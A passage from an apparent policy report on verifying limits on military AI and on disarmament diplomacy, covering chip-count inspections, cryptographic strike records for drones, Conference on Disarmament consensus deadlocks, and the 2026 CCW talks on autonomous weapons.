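Governments might prefer to exempt military data centres, but a single exempt site of 200 megawatts could hold the whole training run in the example. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. For facilities that already have them, a compromise might be to let inspectors count the chips that enter and leave and check the connections between them, without seeing any code. If a site were restricted to small groups of chips with slow connections between the groups, the armed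 forces could run finished models there but could not easily train a large new one. The agreement would then limit which models armies develop at these sites, but not how they use them.

### Autonomous weapons

An inspector who opens a drone can see whether it has a camera, a radio and a processor, but these parts don't show whether a person or the software chooses the target. A remotely piloted drone may carry all three, with the processor used to steady the picture or help the drone return home. It may differ from an autonomous drone only in one software setting, which determines whether the drone waits for a person's approval.

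Reading the software would give inspectors only limited assurance. They would have to confirm that the code they read was the code on the drone, and that no later update replaced it. Target recognition also usually relies on a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, not written by engineers. Inspectors can test such a network, but they cannot read its rules as they would read written instructions. Armies also have good reason to refuse access to the software, because an enemy who had it could search for disguises that make it misidentify a tank.

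In a 2013 paper on compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states verify human control through records of each engagement. A state would seal each record, commit to it cryptographically, and open it if others had reason to question the attack.

Suppose an operator approves a drone strike at 14:05. The system stores the images the operator saw, the order and the time. It then runs the record through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single character produces a different code, and it is practically impossible to construct another file with the same code. The state sends only the code to an international body, which learns nothing about the strike from it. If another government later claims that no human approved the attack, the state opens the record to inspectors, who repeat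 the calculation. If the codes match, nobody has altered the record since the state sent in the code.

The method checks records rather than hardware, and it lets a state keep most of those records secret. But a matching code proves only that a record has not changed since it was sealed, so a state could seal a false one. For example, it could let a drone choose its target and have software forge an operator's approval a second later. Tamper-resistant recorders would make this harder, although they would be in the possession of the state that wants to cheat.

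A state could also fail to record some attacks. Inspectors would notice only if they had separate evidence of a strike and could connect it to a particular drone, which is difficult when both sides use similar models. There would also be many records. Independent analysts think Ukraine made roughly four million drones in 2025. If its forces used each of them for one attack over a year, they would produce about 11,000 records a day. Computers can store that many, and inspectors could open a sample, but each one they opened might reveal where an operator was or how well a sensor works.

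Even a genuine record may not settle whether a person was in control. It can show that an operator pressed a button two seconds after the software marked a target, but not whether the operator thought before pressing it. Because the records begin with the first attack, they can't reveal beforehand that a state has prepared thousands of drones to operate without human control. They could therefore help enforce a rule on how such weapons are used, but not verify a limit on possessing them.

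### Missing measurements and political access

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that limits on AI can be verified yet, because AI has no equivalent of the neutron detectors that inspectors used on missiles. They argue that no agreed measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are developing methods to work out what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

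This is a strong objection to any treaty that requires military AI to be safe, reliable or unlikely to escalate a crisis. It is weaker against limits on computing, because chip counts, power use and data rates are physical quantities, and engineers from rival countries can agree on how to measure them. But these quantities are only a rough guide to what a model can do, whereas everyone assumed that a warhead counted under New START would explode.

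Scher and Thiergart also accept that most of the methods are unfinished, but they reply that greater access can often replace missing technology. If monitoring built into the chips is unreliable, inspectors can live at the data centre and read the code. If inspectors might leak secrets, their hosts can restrict their communications until the secrets are out of date, which in AI may take only months or a couple of years. If nothing else gives enough assurance, the owner can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

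The reply shows that verification does not have to wait for perfect hardware. But much of the unfinished technology is meant to reduce the access inspectors need, and access is what rival governments are least willing to give. Scher and Thiergart assume "substantial political will", of the kind that might follow a disaster. In 2022, Russia refused to let New START inspections resume, although both sides had used the procedures for years and the inspections revealed far less than reading military code would.

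Access also does little to uncover hidden chips, because inspectors can enter only buildings that someone has reason to suspect. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work.

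## How the Conference on Disarmament negotiates

New START needed the agreement of only two governments. A limit on military AI would probably need many more, because so many countries build or buy drones and software. The Conference on Disarmament is the standing forum for negotiating arms control agreements among many countries.

The Conference on Disarmament (2003) set out its procedure in 47 rules. Its 65 members, including the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, take part as equals. They meet for 24 weeks a year. The presidency rotates in English alphabetical order every four working weeks, so six countries hold it each year and each waits about 11 years for its next turn. A president who is close to a compromise after four weeks still has to hand over the presidency to someone who may have other priorities.

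Rule 18 is a single sentence: the Conference "shall conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus". It makes no exception for procedure. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, notes that members must reach consensus on every decision, "however small". To produce a treaty they have to agree on at least five things in turn:

1. the agenda, a list of subjects for that year's session
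2. the programme of work, which creates the groups that will discuss or negotiate those subjects
3. the chairs and timetables of the groups
4. each group's report
5. the text of the treaty

A country that dislikes a proposed treaty can therefore block talks by objecting to the programme of work, for example because it lists one subject for negotiation and another only for discussion, without arguing against the treaty itself. The agenda and the programme last for one session, so members must agree on them again the following January. Amending the rules also requires consensus.

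Suppose each of the 65 members had an independent one per cent chance of objecting to any given decision. A single decision would then pass with probability 0.99^65, or about 52 per cent, and five in a row with probability 0.99^325, or about 4 per cent. With only two countries, five in a row would pass with probability 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. Real objections are not independent, since most members almost never object and a few object repeatedly for the same reasons. But the calculation shows how easily consensus among 65 members can fail, even when none of them is determined to prevent a treaty.

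Members can raise a subject much more easily than they can reach a decision on it. Any member can bring up any relevant subject at a plenary meeting, regardless of the agenda, as DiNanno did with New START in February 2026.

### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

Negotiators in Geneva worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade and finished it in September 1992. States began signing it the following January. The convention bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. It also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Members declare their weapons and many of their civilian chemical plants, and inspectors visit to check the declarations.

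A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The suspected government cannot refuse, but it can limit what the inspectors see, for instance by covering equipment or switching off computers, much as New START let hosts cover re-entry vehicles. The organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Although diplomats negotiated the treaty by consensus, no single state can block an inspection under it.

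They could do this because the two main possessors had changed their positions. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections that a government could not refuse. In 1991 the United States gave up its demand to keep a small stockpile until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. Chemical companies helped by letting governments hold trial inspections at their plants. The consensus rule stayed the same throughout.

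The Conference began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in January 1994. *Conference on Disarmament*, a guide by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, describes the final stage as difficult, with divisive issues unresolved until the end. By August 1996 nearly all the members were ready to accept a text drafted by the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, but India was not. It objected that the nuclear powers had not promised to disarm by any date. It also objected that the treaty could enter into force only if 44 named states ratified it. India was one of the 44 and regarded this as pressure to join.

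India blocked both the adoption of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty text and its formal transmission to the UN General Assembly. Australia then submitted the same text directly to the Assembly, where a majority is enough to adopt it. The Assembly adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, and the treaty opened for signature on the 24th.

This got around India's veto in Geneva, but India could still block the treaty from entering into force, because all 44 required states, including India, must ratify it first. India has never signed. In 1998 it tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The signatories have built a worldwide network of monitoring stations anyway, but the ban is still not in force, and India is now one of several countries holding it up.

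### The treaty on fissile material

The next treaty was supposed to stop the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. In March 1995 the Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, got the Conference to agree on a mandate for negotiating a verifiable ban. Members disagreed mainly about whether the ban should also cover the material that countries already had. Shannon got them to agree on the mandate by leaving that question open, so that any delegation could raise it once talks began.

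A committee on the subject met briefly in 1998, but in 1999 the members failed to agree on re-establishing it. The next breakthrough came in May 2009, when the Conference adopted a programme of work under an Algerian president. UN Geneva's *Adoption of the Programme of Work of the Conference on Disarmament* (2009) announced the end of more than a decade of efforts to resume substantive work. According to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, the programme created a working group on each of the four main subjects: fissile material, nuclear disarmament, weapons in space, and negative security assurances, which are promises by nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. Only the group on fissile material had a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

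Pakistan had allowed the programme to be adopted but then objected to the practical decisions needed to carry it out, such as the timetable. The groups never started work, and the programme lapsed at the end of the year. Pakistan has opposed negotiations under the 1995 mandate ever since.

Pakistan objects that a ban covering only future production of fissile material for weapons would preserve the existing inequality between stockpiles. Suppose one country has enough material for 300 weapons and its rival has enough for 150. If both stop production, the first keeps its two-to-one lead. Without a ban, the second can produce faster and catch up. A treaty that also cut existing stocks would require the first to give up some of its material. In October 2025 Pakistan called the ban "cost-free" for the countries proposing it. This is largely accurate, since the United States, Russia, Britain and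 France had all announced long before that they no longer made fissile material for weapons.

Pakistan presents its position as a defence of disarmament, but the position also suits a country that wants to keep producing fissile material. A ban on production would stop the growth of India's stockpile as well as Pakistan's, and could be worth having even if it didn't reduce existing stocks. The 1995 mandate would also have allowed Pakistan to raise the issue of existing stocks during the talks, and to block the final text if it lost the argument.

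A likely reason it refuses to let the talks begin is what happened to India in 1996, when supporters of the test ban got round India's veto by taking the text to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Supporters of any treaty can do the same once a text exists, so a government that wants to be sure of preventing a treaty has to prevent the drafting. Getting round the consensus rule for the test ban may therefore have made the rule harder to work under afterwards.

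Other countries besides Pakistan also block negotiations. Pakistan supports immediate talks on weapons in space and on negative security assurances, and later that autumn it accused the ban's main supporters of blocking talks on both subjects and on nuclear disarmament. The Acronym Institute describes linkage, in which a state accepts talks on one subject only if talks on another start too, as a regular tactic in the Conference. If a package is broad enough to include what every member wants, several powerful members will each oppose some part of it.

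### Recent sessions

Since 2022 the members have several times agreed on a programme of work by leaving out any mandate to negotiate. They create five "subsidiary bodies" instead, which cover the whole agenda and discuss where positions might converge. Pakistan cites the sessions of 2022 and 2025 as evidence that this approach works. The Conference's report on its 2022 session, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, has five paragraphs. They list the session's dates, its six presidents and the dates of the next session, but include nothing about the discussions.

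The Conference on Disarmament (2024) and the Conference on Disarmament (2025) issued fuller reports on the next two sessions in the table.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal plenary meetings | 42 | 29 |
| Agenda adopted | 23 January | 21 January |
| Programme of work adopted | 13 June | 30 January |
| Requests by non-members to take part | 39 | 32 |
| Requests accepted | 22 | 16 |
| Subsidiary bodies' reports | All five adopted | Only drafts listed |

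The Conference had a programme of work nine days into its 2025 session, compared with nearly five months into the previous one. The five bodies then held 37 half-day meetings between February and August. Their coordinators wrote reports and revised them as members objected, and the list of documents shows 25 versions in all. The Conference's annual report in September recorded that the coordinators had told a plenary about their consultations, but it listed no adopted report from any of the five bodies. The session produced less written agreement than the previous one, despite having more time for discussion.

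Half of the non-members that asked to take part in 2025 could not because there was no consensus to admit them, although non-members that are admitted can only speak and submit papers. Full membership is even harder to get. Twenty-eight countries that have applied since 1982 are still not members, and the list of members in 2025 was the same as in 2003.

The 2026 session had the same eight agenda items as before and was still deadlocked in August, when Pakistan took over as the year's last president. According to APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026), Pakistan's ambassador, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, opened the Conference's 1,794th plenary meeting and said his main responsibility was to get the annual report adopted by consensus. In late September, diplomats were holding informal consultations on the General Assembly's yearly resolution on the Conference, according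 to the United Nations' *CD GA resolution informal consultations*.

### Rules or interests?

Andrabi also warned his colleagues against blaming the conference or its rules. He said the same body had negotiated landmark treaties under much the same rules, and that when passengers cannot agree on a destination, the bus is not at fault. History partly supports him. The consensus rule was in force when the conference agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, so the rule alone cannot explain the deadlock.

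The Conference's membership grew from about 40 to 65 in the 1990s. By the earlier calculation, this would cut the chance of passing a single decision from about 67 per cent to 52. But India, which blocked the test ban, had belonged to the forum's predecessors since 1962, and Pakistan, which blocked the fissile material treaty, had belonged since 1969. Enlargement may have slowed small decisions, but it did not create the two most important vetoes.

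The Conference on Disarmament can act only if all 65 members agree, and they must also agree before they can discuss a subject. Fihn's *CD discusses revitalisation efforts* reports on an August 2013 debate about whether to reconsider this rule. Spain's delegation said that the rule might not be the cause of the Conference's paralysis but was an obstruction, and that several members saw it as a straitjacket. Russia, the United States, India and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, raised concerns about any attempt to reinterpret the rule, as did Iran and Algeria.

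States object because of their interests, but the consensus rule lets a single objection block talks before they begin. Members could instead decide by majority to begin talks and keep consensus for the final text. In 2013 the American representative made a more limited suggestion in this direction, that some minor procedural questions might not need consensus. The test ban gave Pakistan a reason to treat the start of talks as more than a minor question, and Pakistan can veto a change to majority voting.

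Presidents have therefore tried to alter how members use the rule. In 2015 Jorge Lomonaco of Mexico argued that only a change in the Conference's culture could overcome its differences, according to UNRCPD's *Conference on Disarmament considers issues relating to rules of procedure* (2015). In a 2024 speech, Guterres called the paralysis unacceptable and asked for urgent reform, according to Global Issues' *Deadlock over disarmament ‘not acceptable’*.

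### Negotiating without the nuclear powers

The best argument for consensus is that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. A government that knows it cannot be outvoted risks little by attending, and any treaty that results has the consent of the states with the weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was negotiated under rules that allowed majority voting, and no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks or has joined the treaty.

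In December 2016 the General Assembly voted to hold separate negotiations on a nuclear ban, open to every state and able to decide by vote. The talks began in March 2017 and finished in July, when 122 states voted for the text, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. This was very fast by the Conference's standards. The treaty bans possessing or using nuclear weapons, and it entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks or has joined since.

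Supporters hope the treaty will make nuclear weapons less respectable and so put pressure on the states that have them. That may happen over decades, and a treaty among willing states is a reasonable way to attempt it. But the treaty has not limited any nuclear-armed state's warheads, so it is not a substitute for arms control between enemies.

Votes on AI have divided states in a similar way. In late 2025 the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The United States and Russia also opposed a milder resolution on military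 AI in general, which passed by 167 to 5. Either text would have failed in the Conference. Neither is binding, which also makes them easier to vote for.

### AI in the Conference

The Conference could take up AI without changing its agenda. Item 5 covers new types of weapons of mass destruction. Since 1948, UN practice has defined weapons of mass destruction as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons and any future weapon with comparable destructive effects. A very large swarm of autonomous drones might one day meet that definition, but targeting or command software would not, because it destroys nothing by itself. The main obstacle is the need for consensus rather than the item's wording. When members adopted the 2025 agenda, the president stated that they could deal with any issue within it if there was consensus.

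In January 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent the Conference the General Assembly's recent resolutions on disarmament. One of them, resolution 79/239, concerned AI in the military domain. His report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* summarised the views that governments submitted under this resolution.

Pakistan has made the most specific proposal for the Conference. In its submission under the resolution, Pakistan said it had first proposed a new agenda item on military AI in 2023. It sent the Conference a further note, CD/2450, in April 2025. The annual report describes this note as a proposal for a new agenda item. Pakistan told a General Assembly committee that the note set out which forum should deal with which part of the problem.

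Under Pakistan's plan, the Conference would concentrate on the risks that AI poses to nuclear stability. A new subsidiary body would examine them and then pursue negotiations on measures such as these:

- a commitment to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons
- a ban on using AI to manipulate data in nuclear command systems or to target those systems
- restraint in deploying AI that could set off pre-emptive strikes

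Other UN bodies would handle the rest. The Disarmament Commission, which only makes recommendations, would write guidelines, and the separate talks on autonomous weapons would continue to deal with humanitarian law.

The division is sensible because all nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Conference, and the plan's rules would cover use, so nobody would have to count software. The first measure already has some support. Pakistan points out that some states have publicly promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The third measure is much vaguer, since any AI that helps find missiles could make a first strike more tempting.

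Pakistan argues that consensus makes the Conference uniquely suitable, because it protects every state's vital security interests. But consensus would also let any of the nuclear powers that voted against the Assembly's resolution stop the talks at any of the five steps, as Pakistan itself has done with negotiations on fissile material. AI could also become another subject for linkage, with some members refusing to discuss it until others agreed to talk about space weapons or disarmament.

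The members have not adopted the new item, although Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan steps into Global Security Spotlight with UN Disarmament Presidency* listed military AI among the subjects due for examination in August 2026. Governments have mostly discussed military AI elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) found it on the agendas of forums inside and outside the UN in 2025. The Assembly's milder resolution set up informal exchanges between states on military AI in Geneva, where the Conference also meets, but separately from it. The only UN negotiation on a specific kind of military AI, the talks on autonomous weapons, also takes place in Geneva and also requires consensus. In November 2026, the states in those talks agreed to continue them for two more years, as Texas Public Radio reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI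 killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

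## The negotiations on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons are the closest governments have come to negotiating limits on a kind of military AI. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and covers weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its rules for particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, and supporters of limits on autonomous weapons want to add another. Like the Conference on Disarmament, the CCW makes decisions by consensus, but it has 128 parties, almost twice the conference's membership.

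### From discussion to a draft

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014. An expert group open to all parties has led the work since 2017, as Bruun recounts in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. In 2019 governments agreed on 11 guiding principles. One, quoted in Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*, is that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The principles did not oblige any army to change what it bought or did. Human Rights Watch (2021) urged governments to start negotiating a treaty at that year's review conference, and to go to another forum if the conference refused. The conference did not give a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the talks remained under the convention.

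In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. An instrument could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments could work on the text before deciding whether it would be binding. Shannon did much the same in 1995, when he left existing stocks out of the mandate on fissile material.

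Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it as governments proposed changes. He told a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the group had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years. Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly near the end. During one week in March 2026, the number of states that wanted to begin negotiations rose from just over 40 to more than 70 after a group of African states joined them, according to the campaign group WILPF. By September there were 76, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of these were parties to the convention, about 55 per cent of its members.

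The group adopted its final report by consensus. In den Bosch gave the date as 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. On the evening of 4 September, In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

### Which weapons the text covers

The expert group revised its draft several times in 2026 before adopting the final report. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if a person has set the target's parameters, or if it only damages objects.

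This definition does not mention AI, and some autonomous weapons do not use any. A protocol based on it would not cover the other main military uses of AI, such as recommending targets or supporting nuclear command.

Whether a weapon is autonomous can depend on how soldiers use it. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the United States gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. If an operator picks out a particular tank and fires the missile at it, the American military calls the weapon semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to circle over an area and attack a tank it finds there, the weapon is autonomous. The United States suggested that people who worry about autonomous weapons may really be worried about a way of using them.

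The expert group decided to define autonomous weapons by capability rather than by purpose or main function, which it had also considered. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last session, In den Bosch explained that a weapon meets the definition if it "is capable of" selecting and engaging targets by itself, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished two kinds of order. If a commander names a class of targets, such as any tank in a valley, the weapon chooses which tank to hit and still counts as autonomous. If the commander has identified a particular formation of tanks, the definition appears to exclude the weapon. This fits awkwardly with a capability test, since the same missile could carry out both orders.

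START I's counting rule was also based on capability, but a broad definition would restrict an army less under the rules being negotiated for autonomous weapons, because it only determines which weapons they apply to and doesn't limit how many the army may own.

### Two tiers

The draft divides autonomous weapons into those that states may not use at all and those that they may use under conditions. It prohibits weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or for some other reason cannot be used in compliance with the law of war. States also may not use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

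Most of this is already illegal, because the law of war applies to every weapon. But the December draft did more than restrict use. It also required states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, although they could keep the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures. This limits procurement, but only weakly, because each state would judge for itself whether its weapons belonged in the prohibited tier.

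The conditions on other weapons are more detailed. Suppose an army wants a drone that searches for artillery and attacks it without further orders. Under the December draft, the army's lawyers should review the drone during its development or before the army buys it, to find out whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Engineers should test it, including in realistic simulations, and operators should learn what it can and cannot do. The army should also take steps against bias in the data and against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it.

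The draft calls its general aim "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Before a mission, a commander should restrict what the drone may do, for example by allowing it one attack, only on artillery, inside a ten-kilometre square and within a 40-minute period. The drone should not be able to change these settings significantly by itself, for instance by learning during the flight, and it should have an off switch or a way of disabling itself. If the army later installs software that substantially changes how the drone recognises targets, the lawyers should review the drone again.

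Under the draft, no outsider would check whether states comply. It has no declarations, inspections or joint commission like New START's, and states would exchange experience with legal reviews only voluntarily. If a state sent out a software update that made 10,000 remotely piloted drones autonomous, the same state would carry out the legal review of that update.

### What the last week removed

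The text became weaker before the group adopted it. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version does not refer to design and development or to ethical considerations. It requires compliance only with the law of war, whereas earlier versions covered all international law. Reaching Critical Will reported that the December draft did not mention predictability, reliability or traceability, and that some participants asked for this language in January. It was back by the summer but is absent again from the final version.

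The removal of design and development from the text matters most for arms control. A commander can limit a drone's area and flight time during an operation, but cannot add an off switch that its designers left out. However, the final text kept legal reviews of weapons, so it still has some influence on what armies buy.

Turkey, a large exporter of drones, also put on record that it read the word "must" in the text as referring only to obligations that each state already has. It did not accept that human control means constant control, or that any state would have to share source code or training data. Other governments may read the text differently, but Turkey could join the consensus because the wording allowed its reading.

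In den Bosch called the text a "monumental result". Austria told the same preparatory meeting that the text was "no minor feat", but was well below expectations because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. If each of 128 parties had an independent one per cent chance of objecting, a decision would pass only about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent in the Conference on Disarmament. The experts still agreed on a text that the Conference probably could not have started work on. They did so largely by restating law that governments already accepted and by leaving open whether the result would be binding.

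### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties then had to decide what to do with the text. They met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, an event held every five years. Guterres asked them by video to move towards a binding treaty with clear prohibitions. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference open negotiations towards such a treaty, and Kommersant reports that they wanted a protocol within a year.

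Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, join the debate. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the news agency DPA, reports a narrower demand, that observers speak only at the end, which no other state supported. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, sent the delegations into private consultations. Six hours later he had no solution, though the Russian representative promised him "full, positive and constructive support".

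Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Disagreements over procedure also used up time and, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), prevented the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention's existing rules.

Russia later demanded many changes to the concluding document. On the last scheduled day, a diplomat said that the parties were close to agreeing to negotiate and that only one delegation, which the diplomat did not name, was still actively opposed. Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026) quotes the diplomat and reports that participants saw Russia as the main obstacle.

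Russia's agreement would not have been enough to produce a treaty, however, because the United States also opposed binding rules. In October it had suggested a five-year process, and IBTimes UK, citing NPR, reports that its aim was non-binding guidelines. The states that wanted a protocol therefore faced one objection to starting negotiations and another to a binding result.

Early on Saturday 21 November, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Thöni told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will write the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

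| Proposal | Legal form | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil and six other states | Binding protocol | One year |
| United States | Non-binding guidelines | Five years |
| Russia | Further discussion, no new restrictions | Not specified |
| Decision of 21 November | "Instrument" of undecided form | Two years |

The choice of verb may matter little, since governments that bargain over an agreed text are negotiating whatever they call it. The new mandate also goes further than the 2023 one, because the group now has to produce an instrument and not only its elements. But the parties avoided the question of whether to bind themselves in 2023, and it will come back in 2028, when any of them can block a binding protocol.

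Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the way to a binding instrument was still open. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quoted Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, as saying the parties were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

### What governments and campaigners want

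The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts all others. The coalition Stop Killer Robots asks for nearly the same, with a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. The main reason is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where, as ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) explains. An ICRC legal adviser told NPR that current systems do not understand context as people do. For example, a drone might recognise a soldier but fail to notice that he is trying to surrender.

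A ban on targeting people would be clearer than anything in the expert group's text. A tank is almost always a military object, but a human figure may be a soldier, a prisoner or a farmer, so the ban would allow the easier identification task and prohibit the harder one. Testers could also check whether a drone's software recognises people, although a later update could add this ability. Under a ban on unpredictable weapons, governments would argue about how much unpredictability is too much. The December draft came close to a ban on targeting people by recommending that states use autonomous weapons only against military objects.

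Russia says the law of war already applies in full and sees no convincing case for further restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting in September that autonomous weapons could even reduce harm to civilians. It accepted that people should control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. Austria replied in effect that governments would undermine the law if each interpreted it in its own way. The law of war does apply, but a protocol could set limits that it lacks, such as how large an area a drone may search and for how long.

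Russia's claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm is hard to test. Brazil's chief delegate said that armies were already using such weapons, while experts cited by DPA saw no evidence that fully autonomous lethal ones were in use. Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions, but News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information often does not show how far a person was involved in an attack. Without that information, outsiders cannot compare the civilian harm from autonomous attacks with that from attacks people controlled.

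The United States has an obvious interest in keeping its options open because it is one of the leading developers of AI weapons, but its 2020 argument is still good. If the danger comes from how soldiers use a weapon, a rule about use will address it more directly than a ban on a type of weapon. However, this doesn't justify making the rule voluntary.

China has sounded more favourable to a ban than Russia or the United States, but the ban it has described is very narrow. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it listed five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons. Such weapons are lethal, allow no human intervention at any stage, cannot be stopped once they have started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, a drone with an off switch would be legal, and the ban would cover almost nothing an army would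 want to buy, because a weapon that nobody can stop also endangers its owner. China also specified in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development. In September 2026 it asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls its position "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

India has long argued that a binding treaty would be premature and that the CCW is the right place for the discussion. It voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, partly because it did not want a parallel process. It was not among the five states that opposed the Assembly's resolution of October 2026.

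Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to allow one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This is notable because Ukraine makes millions of drones a year and is fighting a larger enemy. But not blocking a protocol is a weaker commitment than supporting one, and Ukraine could accept the two-tier text without giving up weapons it considers lawful.

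### Going around the veto

Supporters of a treaty have other options if the talks fail in 2028. The first is to call a conference on a new protocol, which Article 8 of the convention allows a majority of the parties to require if that majority numbers at least 18. The 70 parties that favoured negotiations in September were already a majority, so they could get a conference. But by the convention's usual practice, the conference would adopt a protocol by consensus, so Russia could object again.

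The General Assembly avoids this difficulty because it votes. In October 2026, 163 states voted in its First Committee, where all UN members sit, for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The request was more direct than the year before, when the Assembly asked the parties to complete the expert group's text "with a view to future negotiations".

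These votes show that few states are opposed. The 163 states that voted in favour include some that do not belong to the CCW, which has only 128 parties. But the resolutions are not binding. The Assembly could open treaty negotiations under its own rules, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2016, but the states that matter most would probably boycott these talks too.

States that want stricter rules could also write a treaty among themselves, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Governments first discussed both weapons under the CCW. In 1996 its parties tightened the rules on mines but would not agree to a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban on anti-personnel mines, and they signed it 14 months later, in December 1997. The treaty prohibits making, keeping, transferring and using these mines, and gives members four years to destroy their stocks. Norway did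 the same for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to agree on a negotiating mandate. Governments finished that treaty in May 2008.

Both treaties were quicker and stricter than anything the CCW could produce, because only states that wanted a ban took part. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have joined neither. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. A member that borders a non-member has to defend itself without a weapon its neighbor can use, and these five decided that this had become too dangerous.

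The method would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons. A landmine is a recognisable object, so members could count their stocks and destroy them in front of witnesses, but a banned autonomous drone may differ from a permitted one only in its software. Armies had also used mines for decades before the ban, and campaigners could show governments the people whom mines had maimed. Even the basic facts about the use of autonomous weapons are in dispute. A treaty among willing states might still discourage companies from selling drones that hunt people, especially if its members include large markets. But it would not bind Russia or the United States, whose objections are the reason for negotiating outside the CCW.

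### Voluntary declarations

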